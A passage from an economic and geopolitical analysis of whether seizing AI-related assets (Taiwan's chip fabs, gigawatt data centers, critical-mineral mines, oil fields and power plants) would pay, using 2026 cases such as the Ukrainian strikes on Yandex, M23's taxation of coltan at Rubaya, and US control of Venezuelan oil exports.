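The United States depends heavily on TSMC and would need years to replace it. Wei said that nearly all the main processors in AI data centers come from TSMC, and that a customer needs about five years to move to a new chipmaker's process and reach full production. He was talking about competitors, so he had reason to make switching sound hard. In an emergency, a government might also accept worse chips from Intel or Samsung to get them sooner.

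Losing Taiwan's fabs would not shut down existing computers. According to IAPS, the United States has about 75 percent of the world's AI supercomputing capacity and China about 15 percent, a ratio of five to one. In the example below, both countries double their capacity each year in peacetime. If Taiwan's fabs are lost, each country can add only a fixed amount each year, using chips from elsewhere. Apart from the starting shares, the numbers are invented.

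| Three years later | US capacity | Chinese capacity | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peace | 600 | 120 | 5 to 1 |
| Fabs lost, little supply from elsewhere (US adds 7.5 a year, China 5) | 98 | 30 | 3.3 to 1 |
| The same, but China makes more chips (adds 15 a year) | 98 | 60 | 1.6 to 1 |
| China makes more chips, and so does the United States (adds 37.5 a year) | 188 | 60 | 3.1 to 1 |

Losing the fabs narrows the American lead in every case, but China also ends up with half or less of the computing it would have had in peace. A government that cares only about gaining on its rival might call this a success, though it would be a disaster for one that wants prosperity. Chipmakers in other countries would probably do best, since Samsung could charge almost anything for its remaining advanced capacity.

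No market sets a price on narrowing a rival's lead, so denial value depends heavily on what leaders fear. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, note that scholars since Thucydides have seen uneven growth between states as a cause of war. They argue that AI could make this worse, because a sudden advance might give one state a decisive advantage. A government that expected its rival to reach that point within two years might accept enormous losses to delay it. But Rendall and his coauthors don't think China yet appears bent on racing to superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. If they are right, China probably puts a lower value on denial than the most alarming scenarios assume.

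An attacker that only wants to stop the fabs from producing chips has no reason to occupy them. Denying chips to a rival is therefore a weak reason for conquest, even if it is a serious reason for war.

### How China's own chipmaking changes the estimate

China is catching up faster in older chips than in the newest ones. Its largest contract chipmaker, SMIC, increased its revenue by 20 percent in the second quarter of 2026 and held 5.4 percent of the world market, just behind Samsung (蘇, 2026, *台積越吃越多！全球晶圓代工產值創新高 市占72.5%稱王*). The research firm Yole expects mainland China to have 30 percent of the world's contract chipmaking capacity by 2030, up from 21 percent in 2024, which would put it ahead of Taiwan (CRN Asia, *China could overtake Taiwan as world's biggest chip manufacturer by 2030*). But the forecast covers all chips, including the cheap ones.

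The newest chips still depend on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which China can't buy. SMIC has made 7-nanometer chips without them by printing patterns in several passes with older equipment, which costs more and spoils more chips. In September 2026, DIGITIMES's *Weekly news roundup* reported that Chinese researchers had outlined a way to go below 3 nanometers with that equipment, though the plan is still far from a working production line. China is also trying to build its own EUV machine. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a prototype in Shenzhen could produce EUV light but had not yet made working chips, which the government was aiming for in 2028.

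This progress affects use value in two opposite ways. If China can make good chips at home, it needs captured ones less, and the doubled price in the fourth case is no longer justified. But engineers who can build an EUV machine could probably also keep some of ASML's running. If they cut the failure rate from 15 to 5 percent a month, the fourth case would be worth about $99 billion in its first year instead of $58 billion. Captured fabs would therefore be most profitable while China could repair the machines but not yet make enough of its own. That period might be short, because the two tasks require such similar skills.

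The effect on denial value is clearer. The more chips China makes at home, the less it suffers when Taiwan's fabs stop, and the table shows the American lead falling from 3.3 to 1.6 as a result. New fabs in Arizona lower denial value. If Lien is right about their pace, China's production could grow faster than America's for the next few years, which would raise denial value. An analyst should therefore watch Chinese and American output of AI chips outside Taiwan more closely than Taiwan's share of the world total.

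### Whether the fabs protect Taiwan

Many people in Taiwan believe the fabs make an invasion less likely. The journalist Craig Addison named this idea the "silicon shield" around 2000. In one version, China won't attack because its own industry needs Taiwanese chips. In another, the United States will defend Taiwan because American companies need them.

China's reliance on Taiwanese chips now does less to deter it from attacking Taiwan. American export controls already stop TSMC from making the most advanced AI chips for Chinese customers, so China would lose less if an invasion stopped production there, and China's own factories are reducing that loss further. Chinese manufacturers still use many other Taiwanese chips, however.

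The American half may be getting stronger or weaker. Under a trade agreement signed in January 2026, Taiwanese companies have promised to invest $250 billion in American chip and AI industries, and Taiwan's government will provide another $250 billion in credit. Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* argues that closer ties between the two countries' companies could reinforce the shield. But much of that money builds factories in the United States, and each one makes Taiwan's own fabs a little less necessary to Americans. The closer ties may matter more for the next few years, while Arizona's factories still depend on engineers and new processes from Taiwan, but that seems unlikely to last if the Arizona plans succeed.

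There is little evidence that the shield has worked so far. China has not invaded, but American power, the difficulty of crossing the strait and the risk of nuclear war could explain that on their own. China has also held repeated large military exercises around the island since 2022, when TSMC's lead was already enormous, so the fabs evidently don't prevent coercion, though they may still prevent invasion. Trade ties did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine in 2022, even though Russia sold most of its exported gas to Europe.

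China's interest in Taiwan is also much older than the chips. The Communist government has claimed the island since 1949, and it shelled islands held by Taiwan's government in 1954 and 1958, decades before TSMC was founded in 1987. A 2005 Chinese law that allows the use of force if Taiwan secedes or if peaceful unification becomes impossible doesn't mention industry. A leader who wants Taiwan out of nationalism or for its military position might invade even if every fab were certain to be ruined, or might leave the island alone for years while the fabs were at their most valuable because he expected to lose the war.

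## What a captured data center is worth

An invader who can't keep Taiwan's fabs running might still want the chips those fabs have already made. Most of the best ones are in large data centers, which are much easier to run than a fab. A few hundred people can operate a large data center, and none of its equipment needs ASML's engineers. But the contents lose most of their value within a few years, and the owner can erase some of them before the invader arrives.

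### What the site contains

*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace paper, models the finances of an AI data center that draws 100 megawatts. It reports similar results at one gigawatt, roughly the output of a nuclear power plant and the size of the largest cluster in March 2026.

The research group Epoch AI estimates that a data center typically costs $44 billion to buy per gigawatt of server power, with $30 billion going to chips and other computing equipment and $14 billion to everything else. Cooling and other overheads also use electricity, so the cost is lower per gigawatt of power for the whole site, at around $30 billion. If the split is the same, about $20 billion of that is for computing equipment.

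Land, the traditional object of conquest, makes up about 1 percent of a data center's cost. The building, cooling and electrical equipment can last 15 years, but they are useful only to a captor who has chips to install.

A captured site's power connection saves time. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a typical project takes 24 months from approval to first operation in the United States and 42 months in Germany. Each year of delay costs a 100-megawatt site about $550 million, or $5.5 billion at one gigawatt. A state with spare chips and too little electricity could save that much by capturing a connected site. China, by contrast, has more than enough power and land for every chip it can plausibly make, but its production of AI chips will reach only 1 to 2 percent of America's in 2026.

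China would therefore want the chips, which it could move, unlike the power connection. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, had an estimated 100,000 Nvidia chips using more than 200 megawatts in December 2025, so a gigawatt site might hold between 400,000 and 500,000. At 72 chips to a rack, that is about 6,000 racks. China would need a suitable building to put them in, because, as Clancy and Naugle (2026) point out in *AI Sovereignty*, the newest equipment needs liquid cooling and draws a lot of power, which older data centers may not support.

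Stored data could help an occupier govern. Tax, property and identity records show who owns what, so an occupier that held them could collect more from the population. But Ukraine moved critical government and banking systems abroad in 2022, according to the Digital Economic Security Lab's *Data centre warfare* (2026). An invader that captured the old servers would have found much less on them.

Model weights may be worth more than the building, but the owner can delete them, and an open-weight model might do most of the same tasks.

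### A one-gigawatt example

In Carnegie's model, a 100-megawatt site with new chips earns nearly $200 million a month if each chip rents for $10 an hour and is busy 70 percent of the time. A gigawatt site would earn nearly $24 billion a year. Revenue falls as better chips appear. Phillips-Robins and colleagues say the 100-megawatt site's revenue could drop to tens of millions of dollars a month before the owner replaces the chips, which they assume happens every four years. The example below assumes revenue falls 30 percent a year, from $200 million a month to $48 million after four years.

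For a captor, the yearly value in billions of dollars is

*24 × 0.7ᵃ × c × u × r − running costs*

where *a* is the age of the chips in years, *c* is the share that work after capture, *u* is the share of the time the site has power, and *r* is the rent the captor gets compared with the market rate. If the captor uses the chips itself, *r* measures how much the computing is worth to it. Running costs are an assumed $0.5 billion for staff and repairs, plus up to $0.5 billion for electricity. The values of *c*, *u* and *r* are judgments, because nobody has captured such a site.

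| | Good case | Bad case |
|---|---|---|
| Age of the chips | 1 year | 3 years |
| What the owner would have earned | $16.8 billion | $8.2 billion |
| Chips that work after capture | 90% | 30% |
| Time with power | 90% | 50% |
| Rent, compared with the market | 80% | 50% |
| What the captor earns | $10.9 billion | $0.6 billion |
| Running costs | $0.9 billion | $0.6 billion |
| Value in the first year | $10 billion | almost nothing |

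In the good case, the site yields about $21 billion over the three years its chips have left, or 70 percent of what it cost to build. The captor then needs $20 billion of new equipment. If an embargo prevents it from buying any, it is left with only the building and a good power supply.

A captor that can't legally buy the best chips might value them at twice the market rate, as in the earlier estimate for TSMC's fabs. The three-year total would then be about $57 billion, nearly twice what the site cost. Export controls therefore make chips more valuable to the states that might consider seizing them.

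The larger obstacle is finding enough gigawatt sites to capture, because the countries that an army could most easily conquer mostly don't have them. Most of the world's advanced AI computing is in the United States, where American nuclear weapons protect it. The European Union had less than 5 percent in 2025. Phillips-Robins and colleagues calculate that all the major AI data centers publicly reported in Europe have less computing power combined than one Amazon site in Indiana. If each gigawatt site yielded $10 billion a year, a conqueror would need nearly nine in good condition to match the $87 billion that Taiwan's fabs might yield with everyone's cooperation.

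### How quickly the prize ages

Captured model weights can lose value much faster than captured chips. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five standard tests of AI ability in subjects such as mathematics, science and chess. That cost has fallen about 13-fold a year. At that rate, if a captured model answers a question for 13 cents, a newer one will answer it equally well for 1 cent after a year and for less than a tenth of a cent after two.

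The cost of matching a given level of AI performance falls fastest just after AI first reaches that level, by 66 percent a quarter. Two years later, the decline has slowed to 32 percent a quarter. The most advanced models, which an invader would most want, therefore lose value fastest. If an invader captured a model that had just set a record, others could match its score six months later for about 12 percent of the original cost.

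By Roodman and Bye's comparison, computing power gets cheaper at only a sixth of that rate, or roughly 35 percent a year, which is close to the 30 percent fall in revenue used in the example. A captor with good AI developers can also run newer models on the captured chips, so some of the progress that makes the weights obsolete also makes the chips more useful. The 13-fold figure is a reason to expect little from stolen weights after a year or two, but it is a much weaker guide to the value of the whole site.

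Benchmark scores may also exaggerate how fast the weights lose value. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, built a price index from more than 21,000 posted prices and adjusted it for model quality. Prices fell by about half each year. The price of a completed task stopped falling, because newer reasoning models use more tokens, the small pieces of text that AI companies charge for. A company paying for finished work might therefore be fairly content with last year's model. Depending on the measure of quality, the price of matching a captured model falls by 50 to 92 percent in its first year.

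A captor could slow this decline by continuing to train the model, but that takes researchers, data and computing time the captor could otherwise use on its own model.

### What could make it worthless

An owner who has encrypted the weights and data can destroy the keys, which are short strings of numbers, instead of wiping thousands of disks. It can keep spare copies of the keys abroad. Cloud companies already encrypt stored data routinely, and Nvidia's recent chips can also shield data from a machine's operator while they process it. But someone has to destroy the keys before the invader gets them. The owner may be too late if it waits for certainty, but acting on a false alarm shuts down its own customers.

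Locks on the chips themselves are less advanced. Nvidia does have a tool called Fleet Intelligence that tells customers where their chips are. At the end of November 2026, the company said it would require "neoclouds" (companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use the tool to verify each chip's identity and location for American export officials, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026).

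The Chip Security Act, which is still only a proposal, would impose a wider requirement that exporters have some way of checking whether anyone has illegally diverted their advanced chips. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes one version that gives the government up to a year after enactment to impose this and would accept occasional inspections instead of an electronic check. In early December, Congress was still negotiating whether to include the bill in its annual defense legislation. The American chip industry's association called the tracking rules "potentially infeasible" in March. But Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026).

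Chip tracking works against smugglers because they need secrecy, but it does little to stop an army that has openly seized a data center. If the army uses the chips where they are, tracking won't show any change in location.

A lock can stop a conqueror only if it makes the chip fail. Researchers have proposed chips that keep working only if their maker regularly renews a license. Once the licenses ran out, *c* in the formula would fall to zero, and the captor would do best to close the site. No law requires such a lock, and Nvidia said in August 2025 that its chips had no kill switch and shouldn't have one. Customers have good reason to agree, because anyone who could cancel the licenses, including a hacker, could shut down a country's computing in peacetime.

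Losing the maker's software support would probably matter less than people expect. Russia has had little access to advanced chips since it invaded Ukraine in 2022, yet in October 2026 Yandex, its largest internet company, still ran its supercomputers on Nvidia's A100, a chip from 2020. A captor could keep using existing software for years, though it might struggle to run newer models efficiently or fix security flaws.

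Electricity is harder to do without. A gigawatt site needs a power plant's output, and a war is likely to damage the grid. Large transformers take more than two years on average to arrive in North America and can take five, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. If the good-case site lost its transformers and stood idle for two years, its chips would have only one useful year left, and the total value would fall from $21 billion to about $4 billion.

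### The attacks of 2026

Microsoft reported that Ukrainian government data centers were among the first targets of Russian cruise missiles in 2022. Attacks on data centers became far more common in 2026. CEOBS's *The environmental risks from attacks on data centres* (2026) cites a conservative count of 27 by October 17.

| Date in 2026 | Attacker and target | Damage | Stated aim |
|---|---|---|---|
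| March | Iran: two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and one in Bahrain | Damage to buildings, power and equipment; permanent loss of access to data and resources at two sites | Iranian state media said the Bahrain site supported the US military |
| Shortly before October 8 | Russia: data centers in Ukraine | Internet and television outages | No specific aim reported; Russia's wider strikes are meant to weaken Ukrainian morale and resistance |
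| October 8, 9 and 11 | Ukraine: Yandex data centers in Sasovo, Kaluga and Vladimir | Long disruptions to cloud, payment, taxi and mapping services | Retaliation for Russian attacks on Ukrainian data centers and telecommunications |
| October 14 | Ukraine: a Sberbank data center and AI hub in Balakovo | Damage to a site under construction | Retaliation, as above |
| October 18 | Ukraine: a data center in St. Petersburg serving the social network VKontakte | Disrupted services; the company disclosed little | No separate aim reported |

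Most details of the October attacks come from ABC News' *Ukraine's strikes on Russian data centers disrupt key services* (2026). Most of the experts it cites expect repairs to take months or years. The site in Sasovo housed two of Yandex's three supercomputers. Yandex had rehearsed losing one of its six data centers, but Ukraine hit three of them in four days.

No reports mention an attempt to capture a site in these attacks. That is weak evidence that capture is unprofitable, because it wasn't a realistic option. Iran had no army in the Emirates, and the Yandex sites are far behind the front. The attacks are better evidence of how cheaply a state can destroy a data center. The head of Constellation Energy, an American power company, asked who would insure a $20 billion facility that "can be taken out by a $5,000 drone". One cheap drone would rarely do that much damage, but a hundred would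 cost only $500,000.

Denying a victim the use of its data center had high value when the victim had no backup. Most of Amazon's customers in the Gulf restored their operations elsewhere, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*. Storing data abroad limited the harm to Ukraine from Russian strikes. Russia, by contrast, requires companies to store data at home, and sanctions have pushed its critical systems into domestic data centers. The outages in Russia disrupted payments, courts and even glucose monitors. The government may have been less exposed, since only about 5 percent of Russian public-sector internet domains appear to depend directly on Yandex.

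The head of a Russian internet-freedom group told the Associated Press that the strikes had set Russia far behind in the AI race. Connor Martin, who wrote the Council on Foreign Relations article, expects almost no effect on the global race, because by one Russian university's estimate Russia was already as much as three to five years behind the United States and China. Both could be right. Russia can't easily replace its A100s, so the loss is large by its own standards, but its rivals gain little because it wasn't threatening their lead.

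A leading AI country could recover faster from losing a data center than from losing access to TSMC. The owner of a destroyed gigawatt site in the United States could build another in about two years for $30 billion, if it could buy the chips. Wei estimated that customers would need about five years to move production away from TSMC. Destroying a data center would therefore do less harm to a rival, and for less time, than cutting it off from TSMC, unless the rival is already short of chips.

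The same vulnerability lowers the site's value to a conqueror. The defeated government, its allies or a resistance movement could attack a captured data center much as Ukraine attacked Yandex. If there were a 10 percent chance each month of a strike that closed the site for good, it would have a 28 percent chance of lasting a year. O'Brien (2026), in *Targeting Data Centers As An Effective Tool Of War*, expects all sides to treat data centers as effective and legitimate targets from now on, including in conflicts short of war.

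Insurance prices roughly show what the risk costs even a peaceful owner. After the war with Iran began, the price of war insurance in the Gulf reportedly rose to $5 million for $100 million of coverage. At that rate, insuring a $30 billion site for a year would cost $1.5 billion. Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume a much lower rate of 0.5 to 1 percent in their war scenarios, or $150 million to $300 million for the same site. An occupier probably couldn't buy a policy at either price, so it would have to bear the risk itself and pay for air defense.

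### When the host government takes over

A government can also seize a foreign company's data center on its own soil. This isn't conquest, because the government already holds the territory, but it can get the same machines without paying for a war. The power stays on, the transformers aren't bombed, and many of the staff are its own citizens.

Controlling the building doesn't mean controlling everything in it. Phillips-Robins and colleagues note that a data center built by Microsoft in Kenya would remain largely foreign-operated. Kenya wouldn't automatically control the models, it would depend on foreign suppliers for hardware, and the AI systems would fall behind without updates from their provider. The owner could also revoke accounts and destroy encryption keys from abroad. Nexperia's Dutch managers had a similar problem when they kept the European factories but lost the packaging plant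 in China.

The host can often get more by leaving the owner in place. It can tax the site, inspect it, require local partners and insist that certain data stay in the country. It can also threaten to take the site offline. Phillips-Robins and colleagues compare this leverage to that of oil exporters and think that even a single-digit percentage of the world's computing could let a host do real harm.

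In the one-gigawatt example, an owner who replaced the chips every four years would earn an average profit of about $8.5 billion a year, after paying for the chips, the building and running costs. A 20 percent tax on that profit would raise $1.7 billion a year. Seizing the site when its chips were a year old would yield $21 billion over three years if everything went well. For a government that discounts future revenue at 6 percent a year, a permanent tax would be worth about $28 billion, roughly a third more than the seizure.

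If the government waits until the owner has just installed new chips, however, seizing the site would yield about $36 billion, more than the tax is worth. A government that expects to lose power within a few years would have even more reason to seize it. But if there were an even chance that the owner could disable the site, the expected gain would fall to about $18 billion, and taxing would be better again. Either way, the host would also have to account for the other foreign investors that a seizure would scare off.

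The economist Raymond Vernon called a related problem the "obsolescing bargain" in 1971. A foreign company has the most bargaining power before it builds, when the host country wants its money. Once the company has built a mine or a factory, the host can demand better terms or take it over. With an AI data center, the company regains some bargaining power every few years, because the host needs it to bring new chips.

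Under international law, the owner's remedy is money rather than the return of its machines. A state may generally expropriate foreign property for a public purpose if it doesn't discriminate and pays compensation. Many investment treaties let a company take the state to arbitration, and if the state won't pay, the company can try to seize its assets abroad. This can take a long time. Venezuela took over ConocoPhillips's oil projects in 2007, and an international tribunal didn't order it to pay about $8.7 billion until 2019, 12 years in which a data center would have gone through three sets of chips.

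Where technical protections exist, they work faster than arbitration. The owner can keep the keys and its most valuable weights in another country. It can also replace the chips in stages, so the site never holds a full set of new ones for the government to seize.

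## What a captured mine, oil field or power plant is worth

Raw materials are the hardest case for people who think conquest is no longer profitable. Unlike a data center, a mine or oil field has no encryption keys to destroy and doesn't need new chips every four years. Owners can't move the ore out of the country before an army arrives. Digging it up requires no invention, and a guard can see whether a miner is working. If AI makes minerals and energy more valuable, it increases the gain from seizing the assets that occupiers have always found easiest to use.

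### Whether states fight over oil

Meierding (2021) concludes in *The Oil Wars Myth* that states don't start major wars to get oil, though they have had a reason to steal it for more than a century. An article on the political science site Good Authority lists the four obstacles in her argument: invasion damages the oil fields, occupation costs money and meets resistance, other countries may punish the conqueror, and conquest scares off foreign oil companies. As she wrote for Lawfare, many countries need those companies to finance and run production.

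Capturing oil wells does not guarantee a supply of oil, as two World War II campaigns show. German troops took the Soviet oil town of Maikop in August 1942, but the retreating Soviets had wrecked the equipment, and Germany got almost nothing. Japan did much better in the Dutch East Indies, and by 1943 the oil fields it had captured in Southeast Asia were producing about three-quarters of their prewar output. But American submarines sank so many tankers that much of the oil never reached Japan.

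Meierding writes in her chapter *Petro-Myths and Petro-Realities* that gold, spices, salt and iron provoked imperial adventures that oil never did. One reason she gives is that oil became valuable enough to fight over only around 1912, when nationalism had already made foreign rule harder and norms against plunder were emerging. If she is right, a state that tried to seize a mineral made valuable by AI would face the same obstacles.

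Statistical work gives oil a larger role. *The geography of interstate resource wars* (Caselli, Morelli and Rohner, 2015) starts from the idea that a war may move a border. If one country has oil just inside its border and its neighbor has none, the neighbor could win the oil with a small advance and has no oil to lose. If both have oil near the border, each risks losing its own, which makes both more cautious. Oil far from the border matters less because only a crushing victory would capture it.

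*Asymmetric oil*, a short research summary, reports that conflict between neighboring countries is three to four times as likely when one has oil near their border and the other has none as when neither has any. The estimate comes from comparing conflicts since World War II with the distances between oil fields and the borders of each pair of countries.

The two findings conflict less than they seem to. Caselli and his coauthors count armed clashes well short of war, and Meierding accepts that countries sometimes start "oil spats", her term for minor confrontations over a field or a stretch of sea. A state may send a patrol to an oil field even if it would never invade a country to get it. The statistics have an advantage because geology, not politics, determined where the oil is. But neither they nor Meierding's evidence can show whether conquest is profitable, since the statistics don't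 measure whether the winners made money, and a leader may leave a profitable field alone if he expects to lose the war.

Mines are also harder to keep away from a hostile neighbor than the rest of the AI industry. A company can build a data center a thousand miles from the border, but it has to dig a mine where the ore is.

### Which minerals AI needs, and who refines them

AI uses many minerals in fairly small amounts. The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimated in 2025 that data centers' needs in 2030 would equal about 2 percent of the world's current demand for copper, a little over 3 percent for rare earths, and 11 percent for gallium. Rare earths are a group of 17 metals, several of which are used to make strong magnets. The shares in the table are for 2024 and come mostly from the US Geological Survey.

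| Material | Use in data centers | Largest source of ore | Largest refiner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallium | Power electronics, lasers for optical links | None; a by-product of refining aluminum ore | China, about 99% |
| Germanium | Optical fiber | None; a by-product of zinc and coal | China, about 60% |
| Rare earths | Magnets in disk drives and cooling fans | China, about 70% | China, about 90% |
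| Tantalum | Capacitors, which steady the power supply | Democratic Republic of Congo, about 40% | Spread over several countries |
| Copper | Wiring, transformers | Chile, about 23% | China, about 44% |

Gallium is an example of why a map of deposits is a poor guide to what a conqueror would want. Bauxite, the ore of aluminum, contains traces of gallium nearly everywhere, so many countries could produce gallium. China dominates production because its refineries installed the equipment to recover the metal, while Germany and Kazakhstan stopped producing it in the 2010s. A conqueror that wanted the gallium industry would have to seize refineries in China, a nuclear-armed country, because a captured bauxite mine would supply only the ore.

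At $500 a kilogram, the world's yearly gallium output of about 760 tons is worth $380 million, less than TSMC earns in a day. Gallium matters because production would stop without it. China put pressure on the United States without taking any territory when it banned gallium and germanium exports to the country in December 2024. It suspended the ban eleven months later.

Owning a rare earth deposit isn't enough either. The United States has a large mine at Mountain Pass in California, but for years the owner shipped most of its output to China, which had the plants to separate the metals. Separation takes hundreds of chemical steps, and the people who know how to run them are mostly Chinese. A captured rare earth refinery would therefore have some of the weaknesses of a captured fab.

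Chile's copper mines, a more traditional prize, produced about 5.3 million tons in 2024. At early December's price of about $5.64 a pound, and with assumed running costs of $2.50 a pound, they would earn about $37 billion a year. A conqueror that kept half of that production going would make $18 billion, slightly more than the $16 billion estimated earlier for Taiwan's fabs if foreign servicing stopped but most staff stayed. Smelters in many countries could use the ore. AI has little to do with copper's value, since nearly all of it goes into buildings, power grids, cars and appliances, so if the mines are worth conquering in 2026, they probably were before ChatGPT too.

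### Hand-dug ore at Rubaya

Rare earths and tantalum both come partly from mines that armed groups have recently seized and taxed. The Kachin Independence Army, a rebel force in Myanmar, captured the rare earth mining hub around Pangwa in October 2024 and then taxed exports to China. The mines around Rubaya in eastern Congo produce about 15 percent of the world's coltan, the ore that contains tantalum. M23, a rebel group backed by Rwanda, has held them since April 2024, though Rwanda denies supporting the group.

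Men dig the ore by hand, so M23 needed no engineers, electricity or foreign parts to keep the mines going. It taxed the trade, and the money began to arrive within months. United Nations experts estimated in late 2024 that the tax brought in about $800,000 a month and that about 120 tons of ore went to Rwanda each month, which works out to a tax of under $7 a kilogram.

In a press release carried by allAfrica (2026), the campaign group Global Witness says that at least five of Rwanda's seven biggest coltan exporters bought ore smuggled from Rubaya. Intermediaries then sold it to smelters, and it probably ended up in the products of well-known brands. An earlier Global Witness investigation, also on allAfrica (2026), tried to trace more than 2,000 tons of it. Once traders have mixed coltan from different countries, nobody can tell which country it came from, but every customer would know that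 an advanced chip came from a captured Taiwanese fab.

The mine also illustrates, on a very small scale, Coe and Markowitz's argument about the Persian Gulf, because its value depends heavily on the conqueror's own economy. UN experts put the number of Rwandan soldiers in eastern Congo at 3,000 to 4,000 in 2024. The tax comes to $9.6 million a year, or $2,400 to $3,200 per soldier, and the average Rwandan worker produces roughly $3,000 a year. One mine could therefore cover most or all of the civilian output Rwanda gave up by sending the men, though not their weapons or M23's own fighters. An American worker produces about $200,000 a year, so the same tax would cover the lost output of fewer than 50 Americans.

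Part of the profit comes from brutality. *Amnesty alleges killings and torture at M23-controlled mines in eastern DR Congo* (Boechat, 2026) reports that Amnesty International interviewed 26 people about abuses at Rubaya and at a gold mine farther south, and documented the deaths of 18 miners. M23 fighters or guards allegedly beat ten of them to death. Amnesty also alleges forced labor, and says in a release on allAfrica's *Congo-Kinshasa* (2026) that the plunder may amount to the war crime of pillage. A landslide in January 2026 killed about 200 people at Rubaya, and a collapse in March killed at least 200 more. An occupier that spends nothing on safety keeps more of the revenue, as long as it can find or force people to dig.

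AI doesn't explain why M23 took the mines, because the group had been fighting in the region since 2012 and coltan was already financing armed groups around 2000. Global Witness argues more cautiously that AI servers are increasing demand for tantalum capacitors, and that higher prices could make control of the mines more lucrative. That is plausible, but nobody has measured the effect. Manufacturers can also switch to ceramic or aluminum capacitors in many uses if tantalum gets too expensive. If the tax doubled, M23 would collect about $19 million a year, which is substantial for an armed group in eastern Congo but negligible for any large state.

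### Electricity, and a nuclear plant that produces none

Data centers used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or 1.5 percent of the world's consumption, according to the IEA, and only part of that was for AI. The agency expected them to use about 945 terawatt-hours by 2030, which could be too low given spending in 2026. Even so, the expected increase of 530 terawatt-hours over six years is about half the increase in the world's electricity consumption in 2024 alone.

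Cheap power is a weak reason to take territory, because electricity is a small part of what AI costs. The gigawatt site in the earlier example earned nearly $24 billion a year with new chips and spent at most $0.5 billion on power, so free electricity would have saved its owner about 2 percent of revenue. AI companies lack power connections that work now, and waiting a year for one costs far more than the electricity does. That is a good reason to pay extra for gas turbines or to build in another country. An invasion would probably not save time, because fighting tends to damage the grid.

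A captured power plant already supplies nearby homes and factories. If the occupier diverts a gigawatt from them to data centers, it will collect less of everything else it hoped to gain. And unlike coltan, the occupier can't send electricity home without transmission lines.

Russia has run into most of these problems at the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant in southern Ukraine, the largest in Europe. Its six reactors can supply about 5.7 gigawatts, and before the war they produced around a fifth of Ukraine's electricity. Russian troops captured the plant in March 2022. Ukrainian staff kept some reactors running for the Ukrainian grid until the last one shut down that September, and the plant has supplied no power since.

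The Zaporizhzhia plant consumes electricity instead of producing it, because pumps have to keep cooling the fuel. It was drawing 11 megawatts on the evening of September 7, 2026, according to World Nuclear News' *Zaporizhzhia reconnected to external power after 18 days* (2026). Fighting had cut its last power line on August 20, and it ran on generators, with diesel running low, until the International Atomic Energy Agency arranged a local ceasefire so that Ukrainian technicians could repair the line. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Zaporizhzhya nuclear power plant reconnects to Ukraine's power grid* (2026) reports that the plant was reconnected on December 5 after another outage.

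At a price of $50 per megawatt-hour, a normal year's output of about 35 terawatt-hours would sell for $1.75 billion. The plant has now lost more than four years of output, or over $7 billion of sales. Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company, has a plan to restart the reactors in phases, but only after the military risk near the plant has fallen, according to Vedomosti's *«Росатом» подготовил план запуска энергоблоков ЗАЭС* (2026). Rosatom would also have to find enough cooling water, because the destruction of the Kakhovka dam in 2023 drained the reservoir the plant depended on.

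Ukraine still lost a fifth of its electricity. The plant has cost Russia more than it has brought in, but Russia immediately gained a considerable advantage by denying Ukraine its output.

AI demand played no visible part in the seizure, which came months before ChatGPT. In December 2025, the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported that Vladimir Putin had told businessmen of American interest in using the plant's power to mine cryptocurrency. If that is true, negotiators had started to see the plant as a site for computers, but only under a peace deal.

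### Mines and mills in occupied Ukraine

The rest of occupied Ukraine has enormous mineral wealth on paper. SecDev, a Canadian consultancy, estimated in 2022 that Russia controlled Ukrainian deposits worth at least $12.4 trillion, about 60 times Ukraine's prewar annual GDP. Coal accounted for most of the value. In 2025 Russian troops captured the Shevchenko lithium deposit in the Donetsk region.

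Estimates like this one usually multiply the tons in the ground by the market price, and leave out the cost of extraction and the decades it would take. For 2024 to 2026, Russia budgeted about a trillion rubles, or some $4 billion a year, to develop the four Ukrainian regions it claims, not counting the war. If the occupied mines could earn $10 on each ton of coal, they would have to sell 400 million tons a year to cover that spending, nearly five times what all of Ukraine mined in 2013. But flooding, old equipment and low prices have made many of the mines unprofitable, and some Russian companies gave up their leases in 2025.

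The factories have done no better. Two steelworks in Mariupol made around 40 percent of Ukraine's steel before the invasion, and the siege of 2022 left one of them, Azovstal, in ruins. Grain paid much sooner, because a field that has already been sown needs only a harvester and a road. NASA's agricultural program estimated that farmers harvested nearly six million tons of wheat in occupied areas in 2022, worth about $1 billion, though it is unclear how much of that Russia kept.

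The spending also buys roads, housing and loyalty, which Russia wants for political reasons, so not all of it is a loss. Still, it suggests that Russia isn't holding the territory for the income. AI is an even less likely motive, because Russia began the war in 2014 and the lithium it captured has not yet been used in batteries.

### Venezuelan oil without an occupation

The United States captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3, 2026, and took control of the country's oil exports. This is the largest recent test of whether a country can use force to profit from another country's oil, though it falls short of full conquest because the United States doesn't hold the territory and Maduro's vice president, Delcy Rodríguez, runs the government.

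In about four months, almost 100 million barrels of Venezuelan oil, worth an estimated $8 billion, passed through American control, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Took Over Venezuela's Oil Industry*. The monthly value rose from $600 million in January to $3.7 billion in April. Exports nearly tripled, from 380,000 to 1.1 million barrels a day. The figures also imply that the price per barrel roughly doubled, to about $110, as the war with Iran pushed up oil prices everywhere.

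Much of this revenue isn't an American gain. A State Department witness told Congress in April that the department had authorized the release of about $3 billion to Venezuela, and the administration hasn't published a full account of the rest. Some of the early increase only reversed the effect of American sanctions and pressure on tankers. MarineLink's *Venezuelan Oil Exports Remain Stable Despite Stagnant Production, High Freight Rates* (2026) puts exports at 1.08 million barrels a day in October, 21 percent more than a year earlier.

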